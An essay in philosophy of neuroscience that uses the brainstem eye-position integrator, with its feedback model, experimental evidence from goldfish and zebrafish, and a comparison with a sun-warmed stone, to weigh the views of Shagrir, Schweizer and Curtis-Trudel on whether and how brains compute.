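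The circuit stores eye position in its neurons' firing rates. According to *Stability of the memory of eye position in a recurrent network* (2000), each neuron is silent until the eyes pass a certain angle, and then its firing rate rises linearly with the angle. The threshold and slope differ from neuron to neuron. An account of the circuit has to explain how the firing lasts, because the effect of a brief input on a single neuron on its own decays with a time constant of about 5 milliseconds, while the eyes have to stay still for seconds.

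### Feedback that almost cancels a leak

A simple model treats the whole circuit as having one firing rate, r, measured from its level when the eyes look straight ahead:

τ dr/dt = −r + wr + v

Here v is the velocity signal and τ is the time constant with which activity fades if nothing sustains it. The term −r is a leak. The term wr is feedback, the activity that the neurons send back to one another, and w is its strength. We can combine the two:

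τ dr/dt = −(1 − w)r + v

Once the velocity signal stops, v is zero, and dividing by 1 − w gives:

[τ/(1 − w)] dr/dt = −r

This is exponential decay with a time constant of τ/(1 − w) instead of τ. The time constant is how long r takes to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value. If τ is 0.1 seconds and w is 0.995, the time constant is 0.1/0.005 = 20 seconds. If w is exactly 1, the feedback cancels the leak, and r changes only when a velocity signal arrives. In that case, r is a perfect running total of v, divided by τ.

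Suppose that one unit of r holds the eyes one degree further to the right. A velocity signal of 10 that lasts 0.05 seconds raises r by 10 × 0.05/0.1 = 5, so the eyes turn 5 degrees. With w at 0.995, they slip back by about half a degree over the next two seconds. Other values of w do much worse or slightly better:

| Feedback strength w | Effective time constant when τ = 0.1 s | Share of the signal left after 2 s |
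|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 s | Almost nothing |
| 0.9 | 1 s | 14% |
| 0.99 | 10 s | 82% |
| 0.995 | 20 s | 90% |
| 0.999 | 100 s | 98% |
| 1 | No decay | 100% |
| 1.005 | The signal grows | 111% |

*Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2011) reports measured time constants in goldfish ranging from 29 to 95 seconds, with a mean of 66. If τ is 0.1 seconds, w must lie between about 0.9966 and 0.9989.

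A τ of 0.1 seconds is much longer than a neuron's own time constant of 5 milliseconds, but we can justify it if the connections between neurons act slowly. Slow connections also make the circuit less fragile. Lowering w by 0.001 shortens the circuit's time constant from 20 seconds to about 17 seconds if τ is 0.1 seconds, but to only 4 seconds if τ is 5 milliseconds. *Stability of the memory of eye position in a recurrent network* likewise found that long synaptic time constants made its more realistic model less sensitive to errors in the feedback.

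An animal still has to set the feedback correctly and keep it that way. *Lyapunov theory demonstrating a fundamental limit on the speed of systems consolidation* (2025) suggests that the cerebellum may tune the circuit using visual information about errors. In *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, a learning rule retuned a simulated circuit after a disturbance. With continuing noise of 5 per cent, the circuit reached a mean time constant of 41.4 seconds, within the range measured in goldfish.

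### Damaging and mapping the circuit

The model predicts that losing feedback should make the eyes drift back to the centre. Cannon and Robinson saw this in monkeys after damaging the nucleus prepositus hypoglossi, a region of the brainstem. People with a damaged integrator have gaze-evoked nystagmus, in which their eyes drift back from wherever they try to look.

Drift alone doesn't prove that the damaged region does the integrating. *A Neuroanatomically Grounded Optimal Control Model of the Compensatory Eye Movement System* (2020), which models the eye movements of mice, defends another explanation. Neurons in this region fire almost exactly as the motor neurons do, and they also send signals to the cerebellum, so they may be giving it a copy of the motor command, which it uses to predict what the eyes will do. Damage would then cause drift by depriving the cerebellum of that copy.

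Researchers looked for the source of the persistence in goldfish. In 2001, Aksay and colleagues recorded from single neurons while the fish moved their eyes spontaneously, and also manipulated the neurons' activity. *Goldfish calculus*, in The Scientist, reports that a neuron's firing rate stayed up because the signals reaching it from other neurons had changed, not because of its own pacemaker currents. That favours feedback through the network. *Neuronal basis of horizontal eye velocity-to-position integration*, a dissertation also on goldfish, instead favoured a mechanism inside individual cells, after excluding two circuits as the source. Without the connections between the two sides of the brain, the fish could still hold their eyes in position, though over a smaller range. Inactivating the cerebellum prevented training from changing the time constant and abolished changes already made,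 but the fish could still hold their gaze.

Those results leave open the possibility of feedback within each side of the brainstem. The integrator has two opposing populations of neurons. As the eyes turn in a given direction, one population fires more and the other fires less. According to *Functional dissection of circuitry in a neural integrator* (2007), a leading hypothesis was that the two populations sustain the signal by inhibiting each other. If one falls silent, it stops inhibiting the other, which then fires more and keeps the first silent. If this were the only source of feedback, silencing one side should abolish the memory. But *Optogenetic perturbations reveal the dynamics of an oculomotor integrator* (2014) describes how fish with one side silenced could still hold their eyes steady in the opposite half of their range, where the intact neurons fired steadily. Each side must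 therefore have some way of sustaining its own activity.

Vishwanathan, Sood and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting modular functions and neural coding of behavior*, looked for the feedback in the wiring of a larval zebrafish's brainstem. They reconstructed 2,884 neurons and 75,163 synapses from electron microscope images. Among 540 neurons with many connections back to one another, a clustering program found one group that mainly sent signals to neurons controlling the eyes and another that mainly sent them to neurons controlling the body. The eye group had a part for each eye, and each part contained a loop of three blocks of neurons that could provide the positive feedback. The researchers then built a network model from the measured connections. Its predictions of how neurons would encode eye position agreed statistically with recordings of neural activity in other larvae.

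The evidence for feedback through the network is now strong, though processes inside the cells may also contribute. The model with a single r is certainly too simple, because it gives the whole circuit one time constant. Miri, Daie and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial gradients and multidimensional dynamics in a neural integrator circuit*, measured how long firing persisted in many neurons and found gradients across the circuit.

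### The stone integrates too

A stone in the sun adds up the heat it receives. Let θ be how much warmer the stone is than the air, P the heat reaching it each second, C the heat needed to warm it by one degree, and k the heat it loses each second for every degree of θ. Then C dθ/dt = −kθ + P, and dividing by k gives:

(C/k) dθ/dt = −θ + P/k

This is the circuit's equation with no feedback, with the stone's temperature in place of r and C/k in place of τ. Suppose the stone needs 800 joules to warm by one degree and loses 0.4 joules per second for each degree. Its time constant is 800/0.4 = 2,000 seconds, 100 times the circuit's 20 seconds. If a brief burst of sunlight supplies 4,000 joules, the stone warms by 5 degrees and loses only about 0.005 degrees in the next two seconds, so by this measure it integrates better than the brain does.

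The usual replies to Putnam's rock don't apply here. Temperature is a natural quantity, so nobody had to group strange physical conditions together to get this result. The stone would have warmed by 10 degrees if it had received twice the heat, and its cooling in the evening doesn't matter because heat now counts as an input. On the mechanistic account the stone still doesn't compute, because adding up heat isn't its function. But that doesn't yet explain what we learn about the eyes by calling the circuit an integrator.

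### Matching the world

Shagrir agrees that we can view anything as a computer. In the 2006 paper, he asks why we do so with brains but not with stomachs or washing machines. He answers that we use computational explanations for what he calls semantic tasks, which we specify by what a system's states carry information about.

His main example is reaching for an object. The retina registers where the object is relative to the direction of gaze, but the brain may need to know where it is relative to the head. If the eyes are turned 10 degrees to the right and the image is 5 degrees to the right of the centre of gaze, the object is 15 degrees to the right of where the head is pointing. Andersen and colleagues recorded from cells in part of the parietal cortex of awake monkeys. Of these cells, 15 per cent responded only to eye position, 21 per cent responded to the image's place on the retina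 regardless of eye position, and 57 per cent combined the two. Zipser and Andersen then trained an artificial network, with 64 inputs for the retina and 32 for eye position, to give the object's direction relative to the head. Units in its middle layer came to combine the two kinds of information much as the monkeys' cells do.

Shagrir thinks that even if we knew every electrical and chemical step between the cells that receive this information and the output cells, we still wouldn't know why the output cells carry information about the object's direction and not, for example, its colour. We understand this only when we see that the mathematical relation between the signals matches the relation between the things they represent.

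The eye integrator, which Shagrir discussed in 2014, fits this account well. Eye position is the integral of eye velocity, and the circuit's output is the integral of its input. So if the input carries information about velocity, the output carries information about position. A circuit that multiplied its input by three would be just as lawful, but its output would end when the input pulse ended.

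The match depends on the world as well as on the neurons. Shagrir illustrates this with David Marr's theory of vision, in which certain cells detect the edges of objects by responding to sudden changes in brightness. If light reflected from surfaces very differently, the same formula would still describe the cells' activity, but the cells would no longer carry information about edges.

A critic can answer that the stone has a match too. If the heat reaching it each second carries information about how brightly the sun is shining, its temperature carries information about how much sunshine there has been. Shagrir can accept this and reply that we aren't trying to explain how stones keep track of sunshine, but then the difference between the brain and the stone depends on our interests.

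The integrator suggests a better answer. The eye muscles need a steady signal that depends on the angle of the eyes, and the eyes would slip if the circuit's output didn't match that angle. Nothing in or around the stone depends in this way on its temperature matching the total sunshine. This answer keeps the most valuable part of Shagrir's account, the match with the world, but it doesn't obviously require neurons to represent anything, since we can explain why integration works by describing what the muscles need.

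### Parts, breakdowns and particular computations

Knowing that the circuit must integrate doesn't tell us how it does so. If we multiply the model's equation by 200, with τ at 0.1 seconds and w at 0.995, we get:

20 dr/dt = −r + 200v

The same equation describes a set of cells without feedback that each have a time constant of 20 seconds and a strong response to input. Someone who recorded only the velocity signals and the eye movements could not tell the two circuits apart. Mechanists such as Piccinini therefore want an explanation to identify the parts and what each one contributes. Cutting the connections between neurons should distinguish the two circuits, because it would destroy a memory that depends on feedback but not one that each cell holds separately. The silencing experiments and the wiring diagram are evidence about which circuit the brain has, and they would be irrelevant if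 saying that the circuit integrates were the whole explanation.

Calling the circuit computational adds more than a label to the ordinary causal explanation of its parts and their effects. The wiring diagram alone doesn't show which of its thousands of details matter. The computational description identifies the total strength of the feedback relative to the leak as the quantity that matters. This implies that very different changes to the synapses will have the same effect on the eyes if they change that quantity equally. The description also explains why the same circuit can hold the eyes after a glance and after a turn of the head. It receives a velocity signal in both cases, and the source of the signal makes no difference.

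A limited pancomputationalist can accept all of this, because the explanation depends on which computation the circuit performs, not on the fact that it computes. With w at 0, the circuit would still compute something, but the eyes would spring back in a fraction of a second. The claim that the circuit integrates with a time constant of 20 seconds could have been false, and the dispute over the monkeys' brainstem is partly about whether researchers have attributed the integration to the right neurons.

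The computation can't be the whole explanation, since the stone also integrates but doesn't hold anyone's eyes still. We also have to mention that the circuit takes its input from neurons that encode velocity and sends its output towards the eye muscles. This isn't a problem for computational explanation, because we also mention the pipes when we explain how a pump drains a cellar.

The limited pancomputationalist's answer creates a difficulty for computationalism as a general doctrine. If only particular computations explain anything, then "cognition is computation" amounts to the claim that such explanations exist, and researchers have to support it by finding them one capacity at a time. Holding the eyes still is barely a cognitive capacity, but it may be a step towards one, because many neuroscientists regard the persistent firing as a simple form of short-term memory. Vishwanathan and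 colleagues note that theorists have proposed similar dynamics for working memory.

### Schweizer: keep the mappings, give up sufficiency

According to these answers, the stone integrates heat, but a bucket of water doesn't run the program for a mind. Schweizer would accept that the bucket runs the program, because he keeps the simple mapping account and instead denies that running the right program is enough to have a mind.

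To show how much computationalism could still explain, Schweizer imagines that neuroscientists can match brain states to sentences in LOT*, an improved version of Fodor's language of thought, and that the rules of LOT* correctly predict both what a person will say next and which brain state will follow. That would be an enormous scientific achievement. If someone then pointed out that LOT* can also be mapped to a bucket of water, Schweizer would reply, "Yes, and so what?" The achievement would be no smaller, because the bucket produces no speech that anyone needs to explain. He doesn't claim that LOT* is true. The scenario only has to be coherent to show that a computational theory can explain a great deal about the brain even if trivial mappings to other systems also exist.

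Explanation then depends on a narrower class of mappings, which Schweizer calls explanatory/causal. If we describe a drinks machine as an automaton, its inputs have to be real coins and its outputs real cans, and its states have to follow the mechanism that leads from one to the other. For the eye integrator, v has to correspond to actual velocity signals, r to actual firing rates, and wr to feedback through actual connections. Schweizer regards these as requirements on a good theory of the brain or the drinks machine, not on implementation itself.

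One objection is that Schweizer has only moved the conditions that others add to the simple mapping account. Chalmers and Piccinini put causal structure into the definition of implementation, while Schweizer puts it into the definition of a useful explanation, and a neuroscientist has to meet the same demands either way. For computational explanation, this seems right, and the disagreement is mostly about where to use the word "implements". It is substantial only if someone wants implementation to guarantee a mind.

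Schweizer also objects that neuroscientists have specified the integrator's inputs and outputs but not the steps in between, so it isn't clear that they have given a computational explanation at all. If the brain integrates by an analogue method, he wants to know how that method works, as we do for a differential analyser (a machine that solves equations with continuously varying quantities). Shagrir's account of the match with the world does not explain how the brain integrates. But the feedback model does describe a method, and in 2024 Vishwanathan and colleagues supplied much of the detail, at least for larval zebrafish. By Schweizer's standard, the case for calling the circuit computational is now considerably better than when he wrote.

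The most serious objection to Schweizer is that his view of the mind suits language, planning and eye control but is less convincing for pain. He treats a mind as a collection of capacities that come in degrees, from simple organisms up to human beings, with no sharp point at which minds begin. A theory of experience would need something to replace sufficiency, and Schweizer doesn't offer it.

### Curtis-Trudel: fix the labels first

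Curtis-Trudel also accepts, for the sake of argument, that every object runs every program, but he changes what the statement means. On his view, a system implements a computation only relative to a labelling scheme, which groups physical states into types and assigns a mathematical value to each type. For the integrator, we could group similar firing rates and assign an angle to each group. Putnam's rock runs every automaton, but only under a different scheme for each one.

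Choosing the scheme in advance answers a complaint about prediction. If a robot crossing an obstacle course runs every route-finding program, we can't predict its route, because whatever route it takes, one of those programs would have produced it. But if we choose the scheme before the robot starts, it runs a particular program under that scheme, and it may not take the route that program gives. We can test the integrator in the same way. Once we have decided which firing rates stand for which angles, the model with w at 0.995 predicts that the eyes will slip half a degree in the two seconds after a turn of 5 degrees, and a measurement can prove it wrong.

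The argument assumes that we can have good reasons for choosing a scheme. Curtis-Trudel says that the right scheme for a brain is an open empirical question, which evidence from behaviour and anatomy helps to answer but may not settle. The integrator is an easier case, because researchers can record firing rates that rise linearly with eye angle. Other cases are harder, and Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps show that a scheme can fit and still badly mislead us. Curtis-Trudel compares the problem to fitting a curve to data, where we balance accuracy against simplicity, and he accepts that we may sometimes choose a scheme for convenience. That is acceptable for a working hypothesis, but it gives us little reason to believe that the brain actually uses one algorithm rather than another.

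Curtis-Trudel argues that rocks don't compute depth as the visual system does because schemes for the visual system refer to things like neurons and firing rates, which rocks lack. This raises another difficulty, because a silicon chip has no neurons either, and computationalists want to be able to say that a chip and a brain perform the same computation. He admits that brains might not compute at all relative to a scheme suited to digital computers, and that digital computers might not compute at all relative to a scheme suited to brains. He expects scientists to avoid most misunderstandings by stating which scheme they are using.

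Suppose an engineer built an electronic replacement for a patient's damaged integrator. We would want to say that it does what the neurons used to do, but a scheme that mentions firing rates doesn't let us say so. We could use a broader scheme that counts anything as integrating if some quantity in it keeps a running total of its input. This would cover the neurons and the device, but also the stone. Curtis-Trudel could accept this result, because integrating isn't enough to hold the patient's eyes still. The stone can't do that because it can't receive velocity signals from the patient's neurons or send a position signal to the eye muscles. The device could hold the eyes still because it integrates and has the right connections, so the computation is still part of the explanation even though the stone performs it too.
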